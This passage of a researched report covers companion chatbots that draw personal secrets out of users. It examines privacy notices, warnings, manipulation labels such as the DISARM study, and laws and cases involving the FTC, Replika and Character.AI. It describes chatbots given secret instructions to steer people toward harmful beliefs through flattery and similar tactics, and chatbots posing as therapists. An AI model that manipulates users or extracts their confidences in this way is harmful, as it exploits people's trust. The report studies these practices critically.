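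A chatbot's manner still matters when people know they are talking to a chatbot. In *Privacy Concerns in Chatbot Interactions* (2020), Ischen and colleagues compared a humanlike chatbot with a machinelike one. People who saw more human qualities in a chatbot worried less about privacy, and those who worried less disclosed more. A reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human is unlikely to change this. Maria told the shopping companion everything in ten minutes, so the reminder would also come too late for her.

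### Telling people why a chatbot asks and who will know

A purpose notice would have told Maria something she needed to know, but giving people a reason also makes them more cooperative, even if the reason is poor. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the favour was small, 60 per cent of people agreed when given no reason, and 93 per cent agreed when the person added that they had to make copies, which explained nothing. In the Chinese experiment by Zhang and colleagues, false reasons were among the most effective tactics. A purpose notice therefore protects people only if someone checks that it is true.

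True notices can also leave people worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers disclosed their interest, they exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after such a disclosure but felt more pressure to comply, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. If the same is true of chatbots, Maria should get her purpose notice from the app's own screen rather than from the companion, and she should be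 able to delete what she has said.

Notices about where personal information goes are mostly in privacy policies, which few people read. *From Awareness to Practice*, a survey of 267 American chatbot users by Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, found that many were aware of privacy risks but did not know how to protect themselves. The researchers recruited participants through social media and acquaintances, so the results may not hold for the country as a whole. An interview study by Kwesi and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that people who discussed their mental health with general-purpose chatbots confused the chatbot's empathy with accountability. Some wrongly believed that the law protected these conversations as it protects conversations with a therapist.

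A short, clear notice might work better than a privacy policy, but its effect can fade quickly. In *Sleights of Privacy* (2013), Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues found that people disclosed less after learning that a wider audience would see their answers. A 15-second delay between the notice and the questions removed the difference. Chatbot users get their notices weeks or months before they confide anything, and a companion chatbot can fill that time with pleasant conversation.

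People may respond more strongly to news of a privacy problem than to general terms. In the survey by Zufferey and colleagues, half of chatbot users said they would be willing to stop using chatbots for privacy reasons, such as a data leak. They might not stop, and by the time of a leak the company would already have their personal information.

### Warnings and training against social engineering

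Companies have trained staff to resist fraudsters for decades, with mixed results. In *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks* (2017), Junger, Montoya and Overink asked shoppers in a Dutch town for personal details. Overall, 79 per cent gave an e-mail address and 44 per cent gave part of their bank account number. A warning against sharing such information did not reduce disclosure, and may have slightly increased it.

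Training can help briefly. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016), Bullée and colleagues phoned 48 employees and tried to talk them into installing software from an untrusted website. About 46 per cent of untrained employees complied, compared with 9 per cent of those who had received a leaflet and other materials one week earlier and 55 per cent of those who had received them two weeks earlier. These groups were tiny, so the exact percentages mean little. In a much larger trial, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing e-mails to more than 19,500 hospital employees over eight months. Trained staff had a failure rate only 1.7 per cent lower than untrained staff.

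Some warnings do work. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt examined millions of warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers and found that people ignored no more than about a quarter of those about malware and phishing. These warnings block the page and appear when the browser has good evidence that a site is dangerous. A chatbot that asks Maria how her month has been gives a warning system much less evidence of danger. If the system warned her about every personal question, she would soon stop noticing, because people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it. In *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), Anderson and colleagues observed this decline in brain scans and found that warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention longer.

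### Labelling manipulation as it happens

One advantage of manipulation labels over training is that they appear next to the message someone is about to answer. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built and tested DISARM, an interface that shows such labels, in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*.

Researchers recruited 500 Americans through Prolific and analysed the results of 488. Each participant rated how true eight statements were, from 0 to 100, and then chose a related topic to discuss with a chatbot. The chatbot was a Google model with secret instructions to steer people towards a harmful belief. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. It used at most one tactic per reply, such as flattery, scarcity or an appeal to authority, and backed off when people resisted.

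A randomly chosen group of 238 people saw the labels. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. If they clicked on the reply, DISARM highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might be working on them and suggested what hidden aim it served. They could also open a summary, laid out like a nutrition label, that showed how much of the conversation had been manipulative. The other 250 people talked to the same chatbot without the notice, tags or summary.

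| After the conversation | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the harmful belief (points out of 100) | 3.3 | 15.3 |
| Average rise in confidence (points out of 100) | 10.7 | 11.2 |
| Trust that the chatbot had good intentions (out of 7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Rating of the advice as biased (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.3 |

The labels reduced the shift in belief by 78 per cent. The effect was about half a standard deviation, somewhat larger than usual in earlier research on forewarning people about persuasion. Participants who saw the labels were also less inclined to act on the advice, but their inclination fell less than their opinion of the chatbot's ethics or reliability. Smith and colleagues did not observe what participants did afterwards, so the study shows a change only in beliefs and stated intentions.

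Participants shown labels challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 per cent of their messages and carried on with the conversation in 40.5 per cent. One who objected wrote, "I need objective advice, not flattery". Those who carried on most tended to shift further towards the harmful belief, although they may just have been easier to persuade. Everyone had to send at least seven messages, so the study can't show whether the labels would have made people leave, which might be the safest response. Smith and colleagues worry that a labelled interface could become a "protective honeypot", reassuring people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot.

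It is also unclear which part of DISARM helped. The blunt notice after the third reply may account for most of the effect, but no group received it alone, so its effect can't be separated from the rest. Participants who had just read that the chatbot was manipulative may also have felt that they ought to say it hadn't swayed them.

The study did not test whether labels make people reveal less. A label could help Maria if it appeared with the companion's question, before she answered. But DISARM showed no labels for the first three replies, and unlike a change in belief, revealing a secret can't be undone.

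The most serious obstacle is that DISARM took its labels from the chatbot's own plan, made before each reply, of which tactic and aim to use. An outside service would have only the text. When Smith and colleagues tried labelling from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on the same 100 replies (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49), and a language model hardly agreed with them at all (0.01 to 0.11). The task is difficult because chatbots can ask identical questions for different reasons, as Maria's two could. For now, reliable labels require the operator's cooperation, and an operator that hides its purpose won't cooperate unless the law requires it.

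### Protections that don't depend on vigilance

In experiments, people have rarely shown signs of noticing that a friendly chatbot was extracting information. It may therefore be better to restrict the chatbot. New York has gone furthest, for minors. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026, forbids operators to offer minors chatbots that:

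- suggest they are human, alive or able to feel human emotions
- ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- use personal matters that the user revealed more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
- encourage the user to keep the conversations secret.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its text and *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) mentions a news report that gives 1 June instead.

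These rules deal with elicitation itself. ELLEgirlBuddy's returned questions and Hello Barbie's references to a child's earlier answers would probably have broken them. Adults get the same protection until the operator has checked their age, and it can't rely on their word alone. Once Maria had proved she was an adult, however, the companion could question her as before. The law also limits what information a chatbot may use in conversation, but does not require the company to delete that information.

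Experiments suggest that such limits could work. Zhang and colleagues' chatbots obtained financial information much less often when they had no target, and in the simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, users disclosed less to an assistant without a memory. But a chatbot that could not use the previous day's conversation could not follow up with a teenager who had said she was suicidal. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the bill would cover homework tutors and language-learning tools and ban ordinary, useful behaviour. The final law exempts some single-purpose tools, but only if they can't respond on other topics.

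Limits on what companies keep would protect people from events that no one could foresee when writing a notice, because a company can't sell conversations it has deleted. Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and Phillips warns that its huge collection of intimate conversations could now be sold or licensed. Even a user who signed up after carefully reading where her chats went could not have known who would own them later.

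Software can also detect sensitive details before they leave the user's device. Casper, a browser extension that Chong and colleagues described in 2024, removes them from messages to online chatbots. In a test on 4,000 artificial prompts, it identified personal identifiers with 98.5 per cent accuracy and sensitive topics with 89.9 per cent. Rescriber, by Zhou and colleagues (2025), highlights personal details and lets the user replace them or make them vaguer. In a study with 12 people, it helped participants disclose less.

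These tools help someone who forgets to remove her address from a payslip before pasting it into a chatbot, but they are less useful against a companion. *Trust No Bot* (2024), by Mireshghallah and colleagues, analysed real conversations with ChatGPT and found that searching for identifying details misses much of what is sensitive, such as people's sexual preferences and drug use. Maria's story about her former husband's gambling might contain no name or number, and the company already knows whose story it is. A filter that removed the story would also remove what she wanted to talk about.

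She could avoid that problem by running a chatbot on her own computer, so that no company received the conversation. This works only if she doesn't also use online chatbots. Zufferey and colleagues found that people who used both kinds tended to share more with the online ones than other users did, apparently because they used chatbots more often and for more purposes.

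## What regulators and courts have treated as wrongful

Notices and filters protect people only partly, so protection also depends on whether anyone penalises a company afterwards. People who agree that a design is wrong may still disagree about what harm a regulator or court should require before acting. Suppose the operator of Maria's shopping companion has stored what she said about her debt but hasn't yet sold it. She has lost control of a secret, but she hasn't lost any money and doesn't know what has happened. Someone who objects to the false pretences themselves can say that the operator has already wronged her, while someone who wants the law to punish only misuse would wait until a lender gets her name.

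### How much harm the law requires

Whether harm must be proved depends on who brings the case and under which test. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone lost anything under its deception test, because it presumes that a falsehood that matters to people's choices injures them. Its unfairness test does require a substantial injury. European data protection authorities can fine a company for using personal data without a legal basis, even if no one was harmed.

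People who sue for themselves usually have to show more than regulators do. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The US Supreme Court allowed damages claims by the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to businesses, but not by the 6,332 whose files had stayed with the agency. By analogy, Maria probably could not claim damages in federal court while the operator only kept her story, but she might be able to once lenders had it.

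In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), a man sought compensation because he was upset that Austria's postal service had guessed his political sympathies. The European Union's Court of Justice held that a breach of data protection law does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The person must have suffered harm, but the harm need not reach any particular level of seriousness. In Europe, Maria's distress at having confided in a lender's chatbot might therefore be enough for a claim.

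### Lies told to get information or money

The FTC has often acted against companies that pretended to be someone else or invented people.

| Case | How the defendant won trust | What it wanted | Main harm alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FTC v. Rapp* (1999) | Callers posed as a bank's customers | Account details to sell | Loss of financial privacy | Settlement in 2000: a ban, and a $200,000 judgment suspended because the defendants could not pay |
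| "Detective Mode" (2013) | Software on rented computers displayed a fake registration screen | Contact details of renters who had fallen behind | Exposure of private details and intrusion into the home | Settlements that banned the practice, without fines |
| JDI Dating (2014) | Invented profiles sent messages to new members | Subscriptions | Money spent on replying to nobody | Settlement: $616,165 |
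| Ashley Madison (2016) | Invented profiles of women, and promises of secrecy | Payments for contact | Money spent, and exposure after a hack | Settlement: about $1.6 million paid out of a $17.5 million judgment |
| NGL (2024) | Invented messages that seemed to come from friends | Subscriptions | Money spent, and harm to teenagers | Settlement: $5 million, and a ban on offering the app to under-18s |
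| Sendit (2025) | Allegedly, invented messages of the same kind | Subscriptions | Money spent, and collection of children's data without parental consent | FTC lawsuit filed in September 2025; its claims are allegations |

James and Regana Rapp's business and the makers of "Detective Mode" lied to get information. The dating services and messaging apps lied mainly to get money, although they also learned a lot about their users. The five concluded cases were settled, so no court decided whether the FTC's theory of harm was right.

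FTC Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented from that theory in *Rapp*, objecting that the FTC had never treated the mere disclosure of financial information as a substantial injury. Congress settled the matter for banks later in 1999 by making it illegal to get a customer's details from a bank by pretexting. It did not prohibit chatbots from using pretexting to get those details from the customer.

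Courts still disagree about when exposure alone is a substantial injury. In 2023, a federal judge in Idaho dismissed the FTC's unfairness case against Kochava, which sold phone location data. The judge accepted that a loss of privacy could be a substantial injury but found the one the FTC alleged was not severe enough. In 2024, the judge allowed a more detailed complaint to proceed. Because a secret in a company's files may never hurt anyone, a regulator who called Maria's companion unfair would also face the argument that the loss of privacy was not severe enough.

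"Detective Mode", which the company DesignerWare made for shops that rented out computers, both recorded people secretly and tricked them into giving information. It could log what they typed and photograph them through the webcam, and some of the photographs showed children or people who were partly undressed. It could also display a fake registration window, made to look like part of ordinary software, that asked for the user's name, address and phone number and sent the answers to the shop. The FTC called the secret recording unfair and the fake window deceptive. It therefore had to argue that the recording caused substantial injury, but for the window it only had to show that the deception was material, meaning likely to affect what people did.

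The dating cases involve methods closer to those of companion chatbots. New members of JDI Dating's sites received messages that seemed to come from interested people nearby, and had to subscribe before they could answer. Ashley Madison, a service for people seeking affairs, used invented women similarly. The FTC would probably look for such invented people in a companion app that claimed to connect its users with real ones. The orders don't condemn flirtation by a program that is openly identified as one.

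NGL invited teenagers to post a link on social media through which friends could send them anonymous questions. According to the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney, the company itself sent some of the questions, including "are you straight?", and then sold hints about who had asked. The regulators mainly treated the invented messages as a trick to sell subscriptions. But a teenager who answered such a question in public would have revealed something intimate to all her followers, so the same facts would also support a complaint that NGL drew out personal information by deception. That complaint would be serious because the users were young and the supposed friend did not exist.

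### Intimate answers under a promise of privacy

The FTC brought a case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service, over its use of answers that people had good reason to give. New clients filled in a questionnaire about matters such as depression, suicidal thoughts and medication. At one time, BetterHelp assured them on the page that their answers would "stay private between you and your counselor". According to the FTC, BetterHelp gave clients' e-mail addresses to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies, and disclosed that some clients had been in therapy before, so that it could advertise to its clients and similar people.

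In 2023 BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds and to stop sharing health data for advertising. It did not admit wrongdoing and said its practices were standard in the industry. The FTC alleged that sharing the data could expose people to stigma and distress and might make it harder for them to get work, housing or insurance. The agency did not have to show that any client had been harmed in these ways, because breaking a promise to keep the data private made the practice deceptive.

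BetterHelp collected personal information with a form, and it was not manipulative for a counselling service to ask whether someone was depressed. A company that broke the same privacy promise, given through its companion chatbot, would be at least as easy to prosecute, since a regulator could find the promise in the chat log.

### Replika and the FTC's inquiry

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was among the first regulators to act against a companion chatbot. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop using Italians' data. Replika was marketed as a virtual friend that could improve people's mood, and the Garante thought this could increase the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The app did nothing to check users' ages, even when they said they were minors.

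In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had no valid legal basis for using people's data in February 2023, gave them an inadequate privacy policy, and failed to keep children out. The Garante had worried about fragile people confiding in a virtual friend, but it did not fine Luka for how the chatbot talked, and a company could correct all three faults without changing that. It also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model behind the chatbot.

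The FTC's inquiry deals with the conversations more directly. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots work, including how the companies make money from users' engagement, design characters, test for harm to children, and use or share what people say. The FTC can demand such answers for research, and the order doesn't accuse the companies of wrongdoing. It matters for elicitation because the companies must answer questions about their aims, which Maria can't discover from the chat.

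### Lawsuits over Character.AI

State attorneys general have gone further with Character.AI, where people talk to characters created by the company or other users. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Investigations* describes an investigation into the company and several social media services over minors' safety and data. According to a State of Connecticut press release, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to Character Technologies and other companies in December 2025 about flattering and delusional chatbots and asked them to commit to changes by 16 January 2026.

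Kentucky sued eight days before that deadline. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first that a state had brought over harm by a chatbot. In the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state alleges that the product leads users to divulge "their most private thoughts and emotions". It also alleges that:

- the chatbots were designed to make people believe they were real, and sometimes contradicted the notice that they were not
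- characters called "psychologist" or "therapist" gave minors advice about mental health without any qualification
- the company took conversations that people had already had and used them to train its model without their consent
- the company told the public that the product was safe although it knew of the dangers.

The first allegation on this list is about false pretences, the third about a changed purpose and the last about advertising. Kentucky also calls the design unfair because it exploits children's trust in artificial friends. The state also relies on its new data protection law, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI*. A court could therefore find for Kentucky without deciding whether it is wrong to coax secrets out of people by honest means. The state wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits,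 according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

The gravest harms in the complaint are the suicides of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta, after long and sometimes sexual conversations with chatbot characters. According to a *60 Minutes* broadcast that Kentucky cites, Juliana mentioned her intention to kill herself 55 times, and the app neither told her parents nor sought help. If this account is accurate, the chatbots drew out the kind of fact that defenders of elicitation hope people will disclose, but it reached nobody who could help, and complete confidentiality would not have protected her.

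Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including a claim of deceptive and unfair trade practices. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The ruling did not establish that the chatbot had caused Sewell's death. Character.AI settled this and other families' suits in early 2026 (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*), so no jury will decide causation in those cases.

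In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. According to Phillips, the state's attorney general alleges that the company has in effect experimented on the public, which is similar to one of Kentucky's allegations.

### The sale of Character.AI's conversations

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell or license nearly all its assets. Disney made the first offer, which covered some of them, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

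Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general warned the court about the private conversations among the company's assets. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, and calls for protections in any sale. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) adds that chatbots had posed as adults and licensed professionals, which may be why some people confided in them. The states' first filing was only a warning, but they reserved their right to object later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

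Forty attorneys general had set nine conditions for a Character.AI sale. Rijo (2026) reported in early November, in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, that the company's standard sale contract included none of them. On 13 November someone registered a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, and the next day Character.AI chose it as the first bidder for the app and its users' data, at $10 million. The deal depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users again, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

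By late November, 42 attorneys general had objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets. The sale would cover more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026) reports that the buyer would also get users' profiles and IP addresses, and the risk scores the company had given some users. Users' chats included sexual exchanges and conversations with "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders.

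The states quoted the company's statement to users in its privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". They said the contract did not limit what the buyer could do with the conversations, or even require the buyer to honour requests to delete them, according to Duncan (2026) in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*.

Dupré reports that the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as first bidder on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The court also ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who will advise it on how the sale would affect users, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

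Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai's app and ongoing business with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to Character.ai's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Both sales need the court's approval to close, and the court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

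In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denies that it is selling user data "to a data buyer". It says that Smirks and Pangs will keep the app running, that chats will be transferred so people can still read them, and that no accounts or data of users under 18 will be transferred. This answers some of the states' objections, which concerned the contract as it stood before the auction. There is an honest reason to transfer adults' chats, because many adults would be upset if a character they had talked to for a year forgot everything.

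The company can exclude only the minors it knows about. Until late 2025, according to Kentucky, it accepted any birth date a user entered, so some children's conversations are probably in accounts marked as adult. A buyer that runs the app can also use the old chats for a new purpose, such as advertising or training another model, unless the court forbids it. The announcement says that Smirks and Pangs is "committed to" high standards of privacy, but Character.AI's users have already seen that a company's commitment is unreliable once it runs out of money.

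In 2000 the bankrupt US retailer Toysmart, mostly owned by Disney, tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. The FTC sued, many states objected, and a Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Congress then changed bankruptcy law. If a company's privacy policy forbids transferring customers' details, a court can now approve a sale that breaks the policy only after an ombudsman has had a chance to report, and only if nobody has shown that the sale would break other laws.

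Character.AI's privacy policy may not have forbidden this sale. Companies often state in such policies that they do not sell data but may transfer it along with the business. The Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog called Character.AI's policy "ambiguous", according to Bot Mutiny. On the false-pretences view, an ambiguous promise should count against the company that wrote it, because users relied on it when they decided what to say.

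The 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe suggests what the court might do. The ombudsman in that case was Neil Richards, who had proposed a duty of loyalty for companies that people trust. Several states objected to the company's sale, but the judge approved it for $305 million. The buyer, a non-profit led by the company's co-founder, promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. A similar order would protect Character.AI's users much better than a press release would.

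Bankruptcy may also weaken the threat of punishment. Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, so the buyer could get users' conversations without liability for how Character.AI obtained them. A state such as Kentucky can usually continue a consumer-protection case against a bankrupt company, but it has to compete with other creditors to collect any penalty.

### Advertising based on conversations

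Companies can profit from people's chats without selling them. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used what people tell its AI assistant to choose advertisements and other content for them on Facebook and Instagram. It announced the change two months earlier and gave people who use the assistant no way to opt out. The change did not initially apply in Europe or Britain. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States. It said advertisers would not see conversations and no advertisements would appear beside sensitive subjects such as mental health.

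Meta also promised not to use conversations about certain subjects, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, but debt was not on its list. If Maria asked the assistant how to deal with a missed card payment, the promise would not stop a lender's advertisement from reaching her, leaving her in much the same position as with the candid companion.

The BetterHelp case does not show that advertising based on chats is unlawful, because BetterHelp had promised privacy, whereas Meta announced what it would do. A regulator would have to argue that Meta's announcement was too obscure or that the advertisements failed the unfairness test. So far the injury is mostly hypothetical. A loan advertisement could exploit a frightened person at the right moment, but it would be hard to prove that a particular chat led to a particular loan, because only the company has both records.

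### Which harms have happened

The cases involve six kinds of harm, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Harm | What has happened | What people fear from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Hackers published the details of Ashley Madison's users in 2015, and blackmailers wrote to some of them | A leak of millions of confessions from a large companion service |
| Advertising | BetterHelp shared clients' details to target advertisements, according to the FTC; Meta uses chats to choose them | Advertisements timed to exploit someone's fear or debt |
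| Fraud | The Rapps' business sold bank details that its callers had obtained by lying | Identity theft with answers that a friendly chatbot has collected |
| Transfer | Character.AI has chosen a buyer for an app that includes adults' chats | Uses of old conversations that people never expected |
| Dependence | Heavy users of chatbots tend to be lonelier and more dependent; families have blamed chatbots for deaths | Companions that pry in order to make people need them |
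| Harm to others named in a chat | The bank customers in *Rapp* took no part in the calls that revealed their details | Exposure of relatives and friends who never used the chatbot |

Exposure of personal information is the best-documented harm, and it has happened to users of a companion service. In 2024 a hacker took data from Muah.AI, a site for sexual and romantic chatbots, including 1.9 million e-mail addresses and the requests people had typed to create their companions. Many of the addresses contained real names. People had given this information willingly, so a leak can ruin someone even if the chatbot didn't manipulate them. Manipulation makes the harm worse mainly by getting people to disclose more information that can later leak.

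Fraud by human impostors is common, and criminals have automated parts of it, as with the Tinder bots that tried to get card details. The experiments with malicious chatbots show that language models could collect the necessary facts. Neither the experiments nor the cases in the table link a theft to answers such a chatbot drew out, although victims might not know how a thief learned their mother's maiden name.

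Dependence is harder to judge. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in different ways for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but that does not show which came first. The effect of subject matter is clearer because the researchers assigned it at random. People who talked about personal subjects became slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but they also tended to be less dependent. The lower dependence does not fit well with the theory that drawing out confidences makes people dependent. However, ChatGPT was not set up to pry in order to create dependence, and four weeks is a short time for an attachment to form.

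Courts have said least about people whom others mention in a chat. *Rapp* shows that the law can protect them, since the FTC acted for customers who were not on the calls. Maria's mother is in a similar position, because the companion learned about her secret loan from someone else. In Europe, she would have rights over that information if someone could identify her from it. American bankruptcy law is less helpful, because its special rules mainly cover details that customers themselves gave a company to get a service. An ombudsman probably does not have to consider Maria's mother, who has no account to delete and may never learn that the chat exists.

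### Manipulative questions without a lie

No authority in these cases has yet punished a company solely because its chatbot manipulated people into revealing things. The FTC's settlements over invented people and broken promises all involved falsehoods. Italy fined Luka under privacy law for how it handled data and for failing to keep children out. Kentucky has come closest by alleging that the design itself induces people to confide, but this is one of several allegations, which it still has to prove.

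Manipulation may be unlawful even without deception. Regulators prefer cases they can prove, though, and it is much easier to prove that a company broke a promise than that it exploited a weakness. To win a case about manipulation alone, the FTC would probably need internal records showing that a company knew its chatbot's questions got lonely people to reveal personal information, as well as evidence of what those people lost. Its 2025 inquiry could uncover such records, but the losses may be harder to prove, because someone who has only told a chatbot too much often cannot show a court any resulting harm.

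Lawmakers can avoid this difficulty by forbidding particular questions. New York's ban on asking minors unprompted questions about their feelings will apply even if everything the chatbot says is true, and the state will not have to show that a teenager's answers left the company.
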